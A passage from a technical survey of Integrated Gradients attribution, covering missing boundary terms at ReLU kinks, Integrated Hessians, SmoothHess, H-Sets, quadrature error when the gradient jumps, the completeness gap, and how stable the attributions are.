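∂IG₂/∂x₁ = 2x₂/s² = 2/9.

These add up to 2, the derivative of F with respect to x₁. But the second derivative of F is 0 except on the kink, so differentiating inside the integral gives the average slope, 4/3, for the first attribution and 0 for the second.

| Method | ∂IG₁/∂x₁ | ∂IG₂/∂x₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True derivative, ReLU | 16/9 ≈ 1.778 | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 | 2 |
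| Differentiating inside the integral, ReLU | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.577 | 0.184 | 1.762 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.777 | 0.222 | 2.000 |

The softplus rows use the formula for C2 functions, which is exact for every β. As β grows, their values approach the true derivatives of the ReLU network.

### The missing boundary term

As x₁ rises, the switching point t* = 1/s moves at the rate −2/s² = −2/9, so the ReLU is active over a longer part of the path. Along the added part, the slope changes from 0 to 2 in x₁ and from 0 to 1 in x₂. This adds 2 × 2/9 = 4/9 to the derivative of IG₁ and 1 × 2/9 = 2/9 to that of IG₂, which are the missing amounts.

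The general case works the same way. Suppose F is continuous and is given by one C2 formula where r(x) < 0 and another where r(x) > 0. Suppose also that the path crosses the boundary r = 0 once, at t*, and let c be the crossing point.

1. Split the average slope in input i into an integral from 0 to t* and another from t* to 1. Each piece now has a smooth integrand.
2. Differentiate both pieces with respect to xⱼ. Besides the usual integral of second derivatives, the moving limits contribute −Dᵢ × ∂t*/∂xⱼ, where Dᵢ is the jump in ∂F/∂xᵢ at c (the slope after the crossing minus the slope before it).
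3. Find how fast t* moves. The crossing point always satisfies r(x' + t*(x − x')) = 0. Differentiating this equation gives ∂t*/∂xⱼ = −t* × (∂r/∂xⱼ) / (∇r·(x − x')), with the derivatives of r taken at c.

Multiplying by xᵢ − x'ᵢ gives the boundary term:

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × Dᵢ × t* × (∂r/∂xⱼ) / (∇r·(x − x')).

In the running example, r = s − 1, so ∇r = (2, 1) and ∇r·(x − x') = 3. For i = j = 1, the term is 1 × 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If the path crosses several kinks, each crossing adds a term of this form. The denominator shrinks as the path becomes nearly parallel to a kink, so that kink's term can become very large.

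Automatic differentiation leaves these terms out. A program that approximates IG evaluates the gradient at a fixed list of t values and averages the results. When x₁ rises slightly, usually none of those t values changes from off to on, so the average slope stays the same. Occasionally one does switch, and the average jumps. The average is therefore a step function of x₁, and automatic differentiation correctly gives its derivative as 0 between jumps. Adding more t values makes the attribution more accurate, but the average is still constant between jumps, so the computed derivative of the attribution stays close to 4/3 instead of approaching 16/9.

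A finite difference avoids the problem if the attributions themselves are accurate. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises IG₁ from 1.3333 to 1.5125, so the estimated derivative is about 1.79.

### Training on attributions

A developer can add a penalty on attributions to the training loss, for example to discourage a model from relying on a particular input. Training then needs the derivative of IGᵢ with respect to each weight θ. For a smooth network, this is

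∂IGᵢ/∂θ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂²F/∂θ∂xᵢ (x' + t(x − x')) dt.

In a ReLU network, changing θ can also move the switching points, and differentiating under the integral sign leaves out that movement. The effect is clearest for biases. If we replace the 1 in the running example with a trainable threshold b, F becomes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − b). At (1, 1), for b between 0 and 3, the attribution of x₁ is 2(1 − b/3), so its derivative with respect to b is −2/3. But the slope of F in x₁ is always 0 or 2, and neither value depends on b, so the software returns a derivative of 0.

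The same is true of every bias in a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs. The gradient within each linear piece is a product of weights, and biases only determine where the pieces meet. A penalty that depends only on the attributions therefore never updates the biases, although they affect the attributions.

The software may return a nonzero derivative with respect to a weight even when changing that weight doesn't change the attribution. Let F(x) = ReLU(1 − wx) with baseline 0, input 1 and w > 1. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the attribution is −1 for every such w, and its derivative with respect to w is 0. A larger w makes the slope steeper but also switches the ReLU off sooner, and the two effects cancel. The software accounts only for the steeper slope and returns −1/w.

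A penalty may still have the intended effect, since the terms the software does compute tend to shrink the relevant weights. But training no longer follows the true gradient of the loss. Using softplus, GELU or SiLU throughout the network removes this error, leaving only the error from approximating the integral.

### Averaging over baselines or noise

Choosing a single baseline can be hard, so some methods average IG over many. Janizek and colleagues describe one called expected gradients. For each sample, it draws a random baseline x' from the training data and a random t between 0 and 1, then evaluates (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ at x' + t(x − x'). The mean of these values estimates the IG attribution averaged over baselines.

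Averaging integrated gradients over baselines doesn't need the Leibniz rule, because it only combines an average over baselines with an integral over t. The two can be taken in either order if the integrand's absolute value has a finite average over baselines and t. Kinks cause no difficulty if, for almost every baseline, the path crosses them without running along them. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

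The derivative of the average attribution again contains boundary terms, one for each crossing on each path, and averaging doesn't generally cancel them. In the running example, suppose every baseline lies below the kink and has inputs no greater than 1. Then, at the input (1, 1), every omitted term in the derivative of IG₁ with respect to x₁ is at least 0, so the average derivative without these terms is also too small.

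Averaging over input noise also behaves differently for first and second derivatives. SmoothGrad adds random noise δ to the input many times and averages the gradients. If F is Lipschitz, the Leibniz rule applies, so the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the averaged function E[F(x + δ)]. The corresponding equality fails for the second derivatives of a ReLU network. These are 0 except at kinks, which Gaussian noise hits with probability 0, so their average is 0. The averaged function is smooth and curved, however, so its second derivatives are not all 0.

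### Integrated Hessians

The second derivatives of F form a matrix called the Hessian. Its entry for inputs i and j measures how changing input j affects the slope in input i, so researchers use it to study interactions. Janizek and colleagues introduced Integrated Hessians in 2020, which apply IG to its own output. The attribution IGᵢ is a function of x, so IG can divide it among the inputs. The interaction Γᵢⱼ is the part of IGᵢ that goes to input j. For i ≠ j,

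Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ tu × ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + tu(x − x')) dt du,

where u is the path parameter of the second integration. Only the product v = tu matters, so the double integral reduces to

∫₀¹ −v ln(v) × ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x' + v(x − x')) dv.

Γᵢᵢ has an additional term with first derivatives. Applying completeness twice shows that the interactions of input i sum to IGᵢ and that all the interactions sum to F(x) − F(x'). If F is C2, then Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ.

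Janizek and colleagues illustrate the purpose of Integrated Hessians with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. With a baseline of zeros, the output is 0 both when the features are both off and when they are both on, and IG gives these two cases identical attributions. Integrated Hessians give a negative interaction only when both features are on, because each feature alone would raise the output but the two together leave it at 0.

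In the running example, the definition still works, but the formula doesn't. Applying IG to IG₁ = 2x₁(1 − 1/s) gives Γ₁₂ = 2x₁x₂ ln(s)/s², or 0.244 at (1, 1). It is positive because each input helps the other reach the threshold. The formula with second derivatives gives 0 for the interaction, and its four terms sum to about 0.901 instead of 2.

Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus after training and explain the smoothed network without retraining it. With β = 10, the interaction in the running example is about 0.240. The paper twice prints softplus as ln(1 + e^(−βz))/β, with a mistaken minus sign in the exponent. That function approaches ReLU(−z). It differs from the correct one by z, whose second derivative is zero, so the error wouldn't change the interactions in a single-layer network, but it would change the attributions.

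Smoothing also makes the integral easier to approximate. For Integrated Hessians on a single layer softplus(w·x) with d inputs, the paper proves that the number of interpolation points (where the software evaluates the derivatives) needed for an error of ε grows no faster than dβ²/ε. The corresponding bound for IG is dβ/ε. The Integrated Hessians proof assumes a baseline of zeros and no bias, which puts the sharpest bend at the start of the path. It therefore doesn't cover the running example, where the bend is in the middle.

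The bounds can also be loose. In the proof for IG, the error is at most proportional to the difference between the slopes at the two ends of the path. For a single softplus, that difference never exceeds the weight, however large β is. In experiments with random networks of five and ten hidden layers, a smaller β did reduce the number of points needed, especially in the deeper network. However, a smaller β also makes the smoothed network less like the one the user wants to explain.

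The paper also tested whether the method recovers known interactions. Two tanh networks learned artificial datasets with five inputs, one built from products of pairs and the other from maxima and minima of pairs. For individual examples, the rank correlation between the method's interactions and the true ones was 0.991 for products and 0.313 for maxima and minima. The Hessian at the input, multiplied by the input values, reached only 0.008 and −0.086. The second dataset has kinks wherever two inputs are equal, and no method in the comparison did well on it. An index based on the Shapley value, which requires no derivatives, reached 0.992 and 0.271 but takes much longer to compute when there are many inputs.

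### SmoothHess

*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) smooths the network's output instead of its individual ReLUs. It convolves F with a Gaussian, as in the earlier section on smooth approximations, and uses the Hessian of the result at the input being explained. This Hessian measures interaction locally, without a baseline or a path.

The difficulty is to estimate this Hessian when the second derivatives of F are almost always 0. Torop and colleagues use a result called Stein's lemma. For Gaussian noise δ with mean 0 and standard deviation h in each input, it states that

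E[δᵢ F(x + δ)]/h² = E[∂F/∂xᵢ (x + δ)].

This is the integration-by-parts formula used earlier for convolution, and it holds for ReLU networks. The usual second-order version replaces F with one of its partial derivatives:

E[δᵢ × ∂F/∂xⱼ (x + δ)]/h² = E[∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x + δ)].

This version requires a C1 function with a locally Lipschitz gradient. For a ReLU network, the right-hand side is 0, but the left-hand side generally isn't. Torop and colleagues prove that, for any Lipschitz F, the left-hand side is the Hessian of the smoothed function. This Hessian can therefore be estimated from first derivatives alone.

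The running example shows how first derivatives can reveal curvature. At a point on the kink, half of the noisy samples land where the ReLU is on and have gradient (2, 1), while the rest have gradient (0, 0). The samples with gradient (2, 1) tend to have positive δ₁ and δ₂, so displacement and gradient are correlated. With h = 0.5, the resulting interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 0.714 on the kink and 0.144 at (1, 1), which is further away.

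The algorithm draws n noisy copies of the input, computes the gradient of F at each, multiplies every entry of the displacement by every entry of the gradient, and averages the resulting matrices. It then averages this matrix with its transpose, because a finite sample may not give a symmetric one. The same gradients also provide a SmoothGrad estimate with little extra computation. The paper proves that a number of samples proportional to d/ε² is sufficient for an error of ε, with constants that depend on the network and the noise. The matrix has d² entries, about 10¹⁰ for a typical ImageNet photograph, so storing it in full is impractical.

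One experiment compared the two kinds of smoothing at the origin of a two-input network. The network had learned Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants, so the average interaction around the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for all but the smallest amounts of noise. The softplus Hessian matched 2.5 for only a small part of the tested range of β, from 0.1 to 10,000. Smoothing each ReLU separately doesn't weight the directions around a point equally, which is related to the earlier finding that softplus attributions at a tie depend on the code.

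Another experiment tested how well the gradient and Hessian predict the network's output near an input. On CIFAR10, with a ResNet-18 network and a radius of 0.25, the mean squared error for the predicted label's score was 0.00098 for SmoothGrad with SmoothHess, 0.0021 for the softplus gradient and Hessian, 0.013 for SmoothGrad alone and 0.30 for the ordinary gradient. SmoothGrad with SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius, though its margin over softplus was often small on simpler images. The test measures average behaviour in a ball around the input, which favours smoothing that treats all directions alike. It doesn't measure how well a method explains the change from a distant baseline.

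### H-Sets

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to find groups of interacting pixels. A segmentation model first divides the image into regions. Within a region, the method starts from the pixel with the largest IG attribution and computes that pixel's row of the Hessian at the input. Pixels whose entries exceed a threshold join the group, and the search continues from them until the group reaches 2,000 features (3,000 for a dataset of bird photographs). By default, the method builds five groups per image.

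The method uses the Hessian only to select the groups, and scores them using first derivatives along the straight path from the baseline. It samples subsets of each group, averages the absolute slope in the direction of each subset, and adds up the results. Because of the absolute values, F and −F get the same scores, so the scores do not satisfy linearity, although the paper claims they do.

Mehrotra and colleagues found that softplus produced noisy interactions, so they replaced ReLU with a function from Zhang and colleagues. The paper prints it as 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0 and z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0, where τ is a small positive number. This looks like a replacement for the slope of ReLU rather than for ReLU itself, because it tends to 0 as z → −∞ and to 1 as z → ∞. But it jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0.

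Away from the jump, its derivative is τ/(z² + τ)^(3/2), which integrates to 2. The slope of ReLU rises by only 1, so a Hessian computed from the printed formula would give each kink twice the correct weight and omit the jump that offsets the excess. The smooth function (z + √(z² + τ))/2 has a slope that rises from 0 to 1 without a jump. An error of this size may not matter much here, because changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 barely affected the results on MobileNetV3.

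Evaluating the Hessian only at the input has a larger effect. The paper plots the function with τ = 0.001, which makes the bend very narrow. In the running example at (1, 1), the input to the ReLU is 2, well away from the kink, and the computed interaction is about 0.00025. This is below the default threshold of 0.5, so the method would find no interaction between x₁ and x₂, although Integrated Hessians, which integrate along the whole path, find one.

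Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on 1,000 correctly classified images for each of four networks. Their faithfulness score measures how far performance falls as the highest-scoring pixels are replaced with estimates from their surroundings, so a higher score is better. The ImageNet results follow.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
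| IG | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.431 | 0.224 | 0.425 | 0.348 |

H-Sets scored higher than IG and four interaction methods on every network, both here and on the bird photographs. DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activations with those for a reference input and doesn't look for interactions, did better on two of the four networks in the table. H-Sets was also much slower than IG, taking 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with at most 0.25 seconds.

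The choice of starting pixel accounts for part of the improvement. With random starting pixels, the H-Sets scores in the table fall to 0.30, 0.17, 0.30 and 0.32. The paper doesn't report a similar comparison for softplus, so its results don't show how much replacing ReLU contributes.

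## Computing the integral numerically when the gradient jumps

Software approximates the IG integral with a finite sum. It evaluates the gradient at points t₁, t₂, … on the path and adds the results with weights w₁, w₂, …:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × Σₖ wₖ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + tₖ(x − x')).

A quadrature rule is a way of choosing the points and weights. Some rules are much more accurate than others on smooth integrands, but a single jump in the gradient removes most of the difference.

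### Five quadrature rules

Four common rules divide the path into m equal steps. The left sum evaluates the gradient at the start of each step, the right sum at the end, and the midpoint rule in the middle. All three give each gradient a weight of 1/m. The trapezoid rule averages the left and right sums, so it needs m + 1 points.

Gauss-Legendre quadrature uses m points that are closer together near the two ends of the path. They are the roots of a Legendre polynomial, rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1. With the right weights, the rule is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1.

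If the integrand q(t) is smooth, the left and right sums are off by about (q(1) − q(0))/(2m), in opposite directions. The lecture notes *Definite Integrals, Part 2* give the corresponding estimates for the midpoint rule, (q'(1) − q'(0))/(24m²), and for the trapezoid rule, which has twice that error with the opposite sign. Doubling m therefore halves the error of the left and right sums and quarters the error of the midpoint and trapezoid rules. If q is analytic, the error of Gauss-Legendre quadrature shrinks geometrically as m grows.

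When softplus (β = 1) replaces ReLU in the running example, the attributions should sum to 1.814. With 10 steps, the right Riemann sum is off by 0.091 and the trapezoid rule by 0.0007. Gauss-Legendre quadrature with only five points is off by about 0.000001.

### What a jump does to the error

Suppose instead that q is 0 up to a switching point t* and D after it, as happens when the path crosses the kink of a ReLU. Any rule then returns D times the total weight of the points beyond t*. If t* moves from one sample point almost to the next, this result stays the same, but the true integral, D(1 − t*), changes by D times the distance between the points. So for some t*, the error is at least half that change. Since m points leave a gap of at least 1/(m + 1), no rule can guarantee an error below D/(2(m + 1)).

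| Rule | Error for a smooth integrand | Largest error from one jump of size D |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right sum | proportional to 1/m | D/m |
| Midpoint | proportional to 1/m² | D/(2m) |
| Trapezoid | proportional to 1/m² | D/(2m) |
| Gauss-Legendre | shrinks geometrically if analytic | about 0.8D/m |

Gauss-Legendre quadrature does worse here than the midpoint rule because its points are further apart in the middle of the path.

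Between these extremes, the error depends on how rough the integrand is. In *On the convergence rates of Gauss and Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature*, Xiang and Bornemann (2012) tested Gauss-Legendre quadrature on functions such as |u − 0.3|^s and found errors proportional to 1/m^(s+1), though they prove this rate only for s ≥ 2. At s = 1 the integrand has a kink but no jump, as in a C1 network such as one with ELU and α = 1, and the error falls as 1/m². A jump corresponds to s = 0, which their theorem doesn't cover, but the formula would give 1/m, in agreement with the argument above.

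### Why doubling the steps may not help

Sundararajan and colleagues use the right Riemann sum. In the running example, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two integrands add up to 0 before t = 1/3 and 3 after it. With m steps, the sum is therefore 3/m times the number of sample points beyond 1/3. With 10 steps, there are seven such points (0.4, 0.5, …, 1), so the sum is 2.1 instead of 2. With 20 steps there are 14, and the sum is still 2.1. With 100 steps it is 2.01.

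Only the step that contains the switching point contributes an error. With 10 steps, that step runs from 0.3 to 0.4. The right sum treats the ReLU as on for the whole step, which is 1/30 too early, so the error is 3 × 1/30 = 0.1. Using 20 steps splits this step at 0.35. The switching point falls in the left half, which still starts at 0.3, so the error doesn't change. With 40 steps, the step containing the switching point starts at 0.325, and the error falls to 0.025.

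In general, the error in this example is the remainder of m divided by 3, over m. The right sum is exact with 9 steps and off by 0.18 with 11. The other rules are erratic too:

| Rule | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sum | 1.8 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| Right sum | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.01 |
| Midpoint | 2.1 | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Trapezoid | 1.95 | 2.025 | 1.995 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1.943 | 1.953 | 2.006 |

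### Exact integration over linear pieces

A piecewise-linear network doesn't need any of these rules. Its gradient is constant between kinks, so one gradient per piece gives the exact integral, provided one can find the pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, do this with an algorithm called ExactLine:

1. For each ReLU in the first layer, compute the pre-activation at the two ends of the path. Call these values a and b. The pre-activation changes linearly, so if a and b have opposite signs, it reaches 0 at t = −a/(b − a).
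2. Sort these switching points. Between neighbouring ones the layer acts as a single linear function, so its output moves along a straight line. Repeat step 1 for the next layer on each piece. A max-pooling layer adds a switching point wherever the largest value in a group changes.
3. After the last layer, compute the gradient at the midpoint of each piece, multiply its i-th entry by the distance that input i moves within the piece, and add up the results.

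In the running example, a = −1 and b = 2, so the only switching point is t = 1/3. Adding the two pieces gives the same attributions as before, 4/3 and 2/3. If the path runs along a kink, the midpoint is also on the kink, so the result again depends on the software's convention.

A layer with d ReLUs can cut each existing piece of the line into d + 1, so l layers can produce as many as (d + 1)^l pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur found far fewer in practice, because most ReLUs never switch along a given line. For three convolutional networks, they counted the pieces between a black baseline and the CIFAR10 test images. They also measured how many samples the approximate rules need to come within 5% of the exact attributions.

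| Network | Linear pieces | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These are averages over images, excluding those that needed more than 1,000 samples. The approximate rules need far fewer samples than there are pieces, presumably because most of the jumps are small and their errors partly cancel. The trapezoid rule needed the fewest samples on average, although for some images it was less accurate than the left and right sums. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that a result could be accurate by luck, with five samples giving an accurate answer but four or six giving a poor one. They therefore counted a result as accurate only if it stayed within 5% for the next five sample counts too.

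*SyReNN* (2021) offers the same exact computation as part of a tool for analysing networks. The main limitation is that the computation works only for piecewise-linear networks. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that this excludes networks with attention or layer normalisation, and that some 14,000 gradients per image may be too many where computing power is limited.

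Polynomial networks also allow exact integration. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a network for graph data with the activation function z + θz², where θ is learned. Each layer at most doubles the degree of the polynomial. With four layers, the output has degree at most 16 and its partial derivatives have degree at most 15, so eight Gauss-Legendre points are enough to integrate them exactly. In their tests, the error at eight points fell to the level of 32-bit rounding. The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of a standard graph network's on all five datasets. But this only helps people who can choose the architecture, since the guarantee doesn't cover ReLU or softmax.

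### Choosing the number of steps by the completeness gap

For most networks the exact attributions are unknown, but they are known to sum to F(x) − F(x'). The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus this value. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap and adding steps if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring it within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear.

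Current tools start near the lower end of that range. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, defaults to Gauss-Legendre quadrature with 50 steps and returns the gap on request, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation. Google Cloud suggests starting at 50 steps and adding more until the gap is acceptable, up to a limit of 100. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoid rule, with 50 steps in its example.

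The gap can reveal coding mistakes as well as too few steps. *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, which Seldon copied from Captum, contains an n-point trapezoid rule whose weights add up to 1 − 1/n instead of 1. Every rule should be exact for a linear model, but with 50 points this one returns only 98% of each attribution, an error that a check with a 5% tolerance would miss.

### A small gap does not certify each attribution

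As Feng and colleagues prove, the completeness gap is the quadrature error for the sum of the integrands. It contains no information about how the error is divided among the inputs, and errors of opposite sign cancel. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁ − 1) − ReLU(3x₂ − 1)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The true attributions are 2 and −2. The right sum with 10 steps gives 2.1 and −2.1, and with one step it gives 3 and −3. The gap is 0 in both cases, and for every other number of steps.

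In an example from Captum's documentation, the errors in the two attributions partly cancel. The function is ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 2). The outer ReLU switches on at t = 1/3, so the exact attributions are 10/3 and −4/3. With 100 steps, Captum returns 3.3428 and −1.3371, which are off by 0.0095 and −0.0038. The reported gap is 0.0057, which is smaller than the error in the first attribution.

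Swain and Singhi note that the gap is therefore only a lower bound on the total error, the sum of the absolute errors of all the attributions. They still consider it a useful proxy because very inaccurate attributions will usually have a large gap. But when Sotoudeh and Thakur used the completeness check to choose the number of left-sum samples, the attributions differed from the exact ones by 25%, 24% and 45% on average for the three networks. A search that stops at the first small gap is likely to stop at a step count where the gap is small by chance.

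Another check is to compare the attributions at m and 2m steps, as *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does for a graph network that predicts weather. This tests each attribution separately, but it can also miss errors. For the difference of two ReLUs above, the right sum gives 2.1 and −2.1 with both 10 and 20 steps, so both checks pass although each attribution is 5% too large. Comparing 10 steps with 11 would reveal the error, because 11 steps give 2.18 and −2.18. Using a much larger number of steps as the reference is even safer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides the output change among routes through the network, compares each contribution with its value at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the differences were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

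### How many steps real networks need

The number of samples needed varies widely across studies. For InceptionV3, an image network with ReLU, Swain and Singhi report average relative gaps of 71%, 37%, 17% and 7% at 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples, so even 128 samples miss the 5% target. They found that the gradient changes fastest about a tenth of the way along the path, where the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Placing more of the samples there reduced the gap at 16 samples from 71% to 40%, but made almost no difference at 128. *GNN-VIEW* accounts for 99.42% of a change in predicted temperature with only four steps, and recommends eight. In the pathway study, the gap was below 1% at eight steps.

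*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the gap of a related path method roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles. We would expect this rate if the gradient jumps, but left and right sums also converge at this rate on smooth integrands, and the method has an additional error from estimating derivatives by finite differences.

Language models tend to need more steps, even with smooth activation functions. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps. The gap levelled off at around 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model was more erratic, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it. The number of steps needed also depends on the baseline. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty to the words of a prompt, used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other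 five. Myana and colleagues used 200 steps for both ReLU and smooth image networks, which they describe as standard practice. These figures don't isolate the effect of the activation function, because the models, tasks and baselines also differ.

A smooth network can need many steps because the error rates for smooth integrands apply only once the steps are short enough to resolve the sharpest bend. With β = 1000, the softplus version of the running example completes most of its bend while t moves by about 0.0015. With 10 or 20 right-endpoint steps, no sample point falls inside the bend, so the result is 2.1, the same as for ReLU. Guaranteeing a sample point there takes roughly 700 equal steps. This fits the bound from Janizek and colleagues, in which the required number of points grows with β.

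Layer normalisation can cause larger errors. In the earlier two-value example, d/√(d² + ε) with ε = 10⁻⁵, the value rises by almost exactly 1 as d goes from 0 to 1, mostly near the baseline. With 50 equal steps, the left sum is 6.35 because it applies the steep slope at d = 0 to a whole step. The right sum misses most of the rise and is only 0.03. Gauss-Legendre quadrature with 50 points is within 1% of the correct value because several of its points lie very close to the baseline.

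## How stable the attributions are

Even with an exact integral, two nearly identical inputs can get very different attributions. By completeness, each input's attributions sum to the difference between its output and the baseline's. If the two inputs have similar outputs, their attributions therefore have similar sums, and the instability mostly shifts credit from some features to others.

Stability matters more now that researchers use attributions for more than heat maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists recent work that uses them to correct vision models, steer language models and locate circuits, and notes that fragile attributions could undermine all of these uses.

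### A guarantee for smooth networks

Lundstrom and colleagues prove a bound on how fast attributions can change. Suppose input i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ, the baseline is fixed, the gradient of F is Lipschitz with constant L, and ∂F/∂xᵢ never exceeds M in size. Then for any two inputs x and y,

|IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(y)| ≤ (M + |aᵢ − bᵢ|L/2) × ‖x − y‖.

For the proof, let A(x) be the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path to x, so that IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)A(x). Adding and subtracting (yᵢ − x'ᵢ)A(x) gives

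IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − yᵢ)A(x) + (yᵢ − x'ᵢ)(A(x) − A(y)).

1. The first term is at most M‖x − y‖, because an average of slopes can't exceed the largest slope.
2. At path parameter t, the two paths are only t‖x − y‖ apart, so their slopes differ by at most Lt‖x − y‖. The average of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so A(x) and A(y) differ by at most L‖x − y‖/2.
3. The factor yᵢ − x'ᵢ is at most |aᵢ − bᵢ| in size. Adding the two terms gives the bound.

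Moving the baseline instead of the input gives the same constant, since at each t the paths are then (1 − t) times as far apart as the baselines.

The bound is often loose. For F = x₁x₂ with inputs between 0 and 1 and baseline (0, 0), M and L are both 1, so the bound is 1.5. The attribution of x₁ is x₁x₂/2, which changes by at most 0.71 times the distance the input moves. With only one input, the term with L is unnecessary, because the attribution is F(x) − F(x') and M alone limits how fast it changes.

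### What a kink does to the guarantee

By the second half of the theorem, IG may fail to be Lipschitz if F contains ReLU or max. The proof uses max(x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0). For the input (1, 1.001), x₂ is larger along the whole path, and the attributions are −1 and 1.001. For (1, 0.999), they are 1 and −0.999. Both attributions switch sign, although the output is 0.001 in each case. (The printed proof has the signs reversed, which doesn't affect the argument.) Moving the two inputs closer together doesn't shrink the difference between their attributions, so no Lipschitz constant exists. The attributions jump at (1, 1) because the path to that point runs along the kink, where x₁ = x₂, as it does for max(x₁, x₂).

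A Lipschitz gradient is sufficient for stable attributions but not necessary. In the running example, F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), the gradient jumps where 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. With baseline (0, 0) and s = 2x₁ + x₂ > 1, the attribution of x₁ is 2x₁(1 − 1/s). For non-negative inputs, its partial derivatives are 2 − 2x₂/s² and 2x₁/s², which are at most 2 and 1, respectively, so the attribution is Lipschitz with constant √5, the same constant as F itself. For example, when x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 changes the attribution from 1.333 to 1.351.

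The stability of the attributions depends on the angle at which the path meets the kink. A small change of input moves the crossing point and the attributions only slightly if the path crosses at a steep angle, but it moves the crossing point a long way if the path is nearly parallel to the kink. For example, for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0.01, 0) and input (1, 1), x₁ is larger than x₂ until the end of the path, and its attribution is 0.99. If the input changes to (1, 1.01), x₂ becomes larger halfway along the path, and the attribution of x₁ falls to 0.495. With baseline (0.5, 0), the same change of input only lowers the attribution of x₁ from 0.5 to 0.49.

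Avoiding exact ties does not guarantee stable attributions. In the first case, they are continuous, but a 1% change in one input moves half the credit.

### A sharp softplus satisfies the theorem and gains little

Replacing ReLU with softplus gives F a Lipschitz gradient, so the theorem applies for every sharpness β. But the gradient's Lipschitz constant L grows in proportion to β. In the running example L is 5β/4 and M is 2, so for inputs between 0 and 1 the bound on how fast the attribution of x₁ can change is 2 + 5β/8, which is about 2.6 for β = 1 and 627 for β = 1000. The attribution never changes by more than √5 times the distance the input moves, whatever β is, so for large β the bound is too loose to be useful.

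In other functions, the attributions' rate of change does grow with β. One example is max(x₁, x₂), written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, with baseline (0, 0). After smoothing, the attribution of x₁ at (1, 1) is 1/2, and the theorem's bound is 1 + β/4. The table compares that bound with the actual rate of change at (1, 1) and gives the attribution of x₁ after x₂ falls from 1 to 0.99.

| β | Bound | Actual rate at (1, 1) | Attribution of x₁ at (1, 0.99) | Error in output at a tie |
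|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.501 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.512 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 26 | 18 | 0.620 | 0.007 |
| 1000 | 251 | 177 | 0.931 | 0.0007 |
| ReLU | none | undefined | 1 | 0 |

At β = 1000 the network is analytic, but lowering x₂ by 1% nearly doubles x₁'s attribution. The last column gives the error in the output, which is larger when the attributions are more stable.

### Manipulated explanations, 2017 to 2019

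*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) is the best-known early demonstration that attributions can be unstable. According to Myana and colleagues, it showed that invisibly small changes to an image can drastically alter gradient-based explanations while the prediction stays the same. Other researchers measured how explanations vary across nearby inputs in general, rather than under deliberate attacks. Lundstrom and colleagues report that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) estimated local Lipschitz constants by searching through nearby examples in the data, and that Yeh and colleagues (2019) did so by randomly sampling points in a ball around the input.

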